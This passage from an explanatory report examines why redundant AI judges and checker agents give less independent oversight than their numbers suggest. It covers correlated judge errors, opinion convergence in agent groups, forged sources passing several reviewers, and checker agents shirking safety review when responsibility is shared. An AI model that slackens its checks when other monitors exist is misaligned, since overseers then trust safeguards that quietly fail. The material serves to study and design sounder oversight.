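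Yang does not claim that the rules and judges are independent. The data showed no clear link between their misses, but a moderate one remains possible. The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 actions from areas that the default rules did not cover, so even a fully independent rule layer would have stopped less than half of what a judge missed there. Yang also couldn't determine how much of the judges' overlap came from shared difficulty, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method. These numbers describe a fixed set of actions and don't predict how the checks would perform against a determined opponent.

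Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses. They measured the correlation ρ between the judges' errors, averaged over all pairs, and calculated

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The errors of ten open-weight judges had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/ρ, or about 4.9. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

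More independence did not always improve decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open-weight ones and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

### How agents make each other less independent

The judges in these experiments worked separately, but agents in a team often read each other's messages, which can create dependence between them.

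In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents went through the rounds alone, reading only their own earlier replies. The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. The solo agents lost variety too, 44% on average, so discussion was only part of the cause. Three ways of prompting agents to keep their own views mostly delayed the convergence by about one round.

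These were small models, and the questions had no correct answers, so the results don't show that checkers would converge on a false verdict. A closer case is Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' simulated trading firm, where agents found the planted fault far less often after reading each other's reviews. C1 and C2 should therefore record their verdicts before either sees the other's.

Checkers that never communicate can still depend on the same evidence. If R brings back a forged document, W's draft will agree with it, and both checkers may approve the draft after comparing it with the forgery. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures this with the smallest number of faulty sources that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three of the reviewers read the same outdated data feed, that number is 1.

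This number is the size of the smallest cut set for evidence. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can never increase this size, because the three who share the feed can still approve the action alone. Using three different models doesn't help if they all read that feed. Requiring all five approvals would raise the number to 3 if the other two reviewers each had their own source, but any one reviewer could then block a good action. The measure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that no reviewer notices when a source is wrong. He and Yu tested it with formulas and simulations, not with working agents.

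Agents may also check less carefully when others share the job, as the teams in the sepsis experiment did. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility and tried several remedies. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everything or each coder had its own reviewer. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

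Making one agent responsible worked better. The manager appointed one coder as safety lead, who had to test the complete program and could change any file. With a lead, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points across five models, slightly more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification and gained 32 points. The specification seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it didn't make them test more. All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

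The same worry applies to people. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises three reasons: one event can defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others (which Sagan called shirking), and people may take more risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these reasons. Norman's example of shirking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had reviewed it, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman guesses that the number of reviewers contributed.

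Shirking can outweigh the benefit of a second checker. If one checker working alone misses 10% of errors, two independent checkers do worse than one once each misses more than 31.6%, because 0.316 × 0.316 is about 0.1.

### What happens to C1 when C2 leaves

A removal test assumes that the remaining agents would do their jobs in the same way. If checkers relax when they have company, taking out C2 may make C1 more careful. Suppose C1 misses 10% of errors when it has sole responsibility, and each checker misses 30%, independently, when its instructions mention the other one:

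| Test | Do C1's instructions mention C2? | Errors that get out | C2's apparent contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers work | yes | 9% | |
| Delete C2 and update C1's instructions | no | 10% | 1 point |
| Replace C2's verdict with an approval | yes | 30% | 21 points |

Both scores are correct, but they measure different effects. A developer who plans to drop C2 and tell C1 should expect to lose 1 point. If C2 breaks without C1 knowing, C1 will keep working as if it had a partner, and three times as many errors will get through as when C1 is told. A developer who measured only the first effect would conclude that C2 hardly matters and might see no reason to monitor it.

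The Shapley value mixes C1's behaviour when it works alone with its behaviour when it has a partner, because it averages over both kinds of coalition. A fault tree instead gives C1 one miss rate for all situations. If the developer measured that rate with C1 working alone, the calculated miss rate for the pair would be 1% instead of 9%.

The size of this effect in real checkers is unknown. Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with whole teams, which also divided the work differently, so their results don't show how much less carefully a checker works because another exists. A developer can measure this by giving C1 the same kinds of planted error under both sets of instructions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in C1's miss rate from 10% to 30%, the developer would need about 59 errors under each set.
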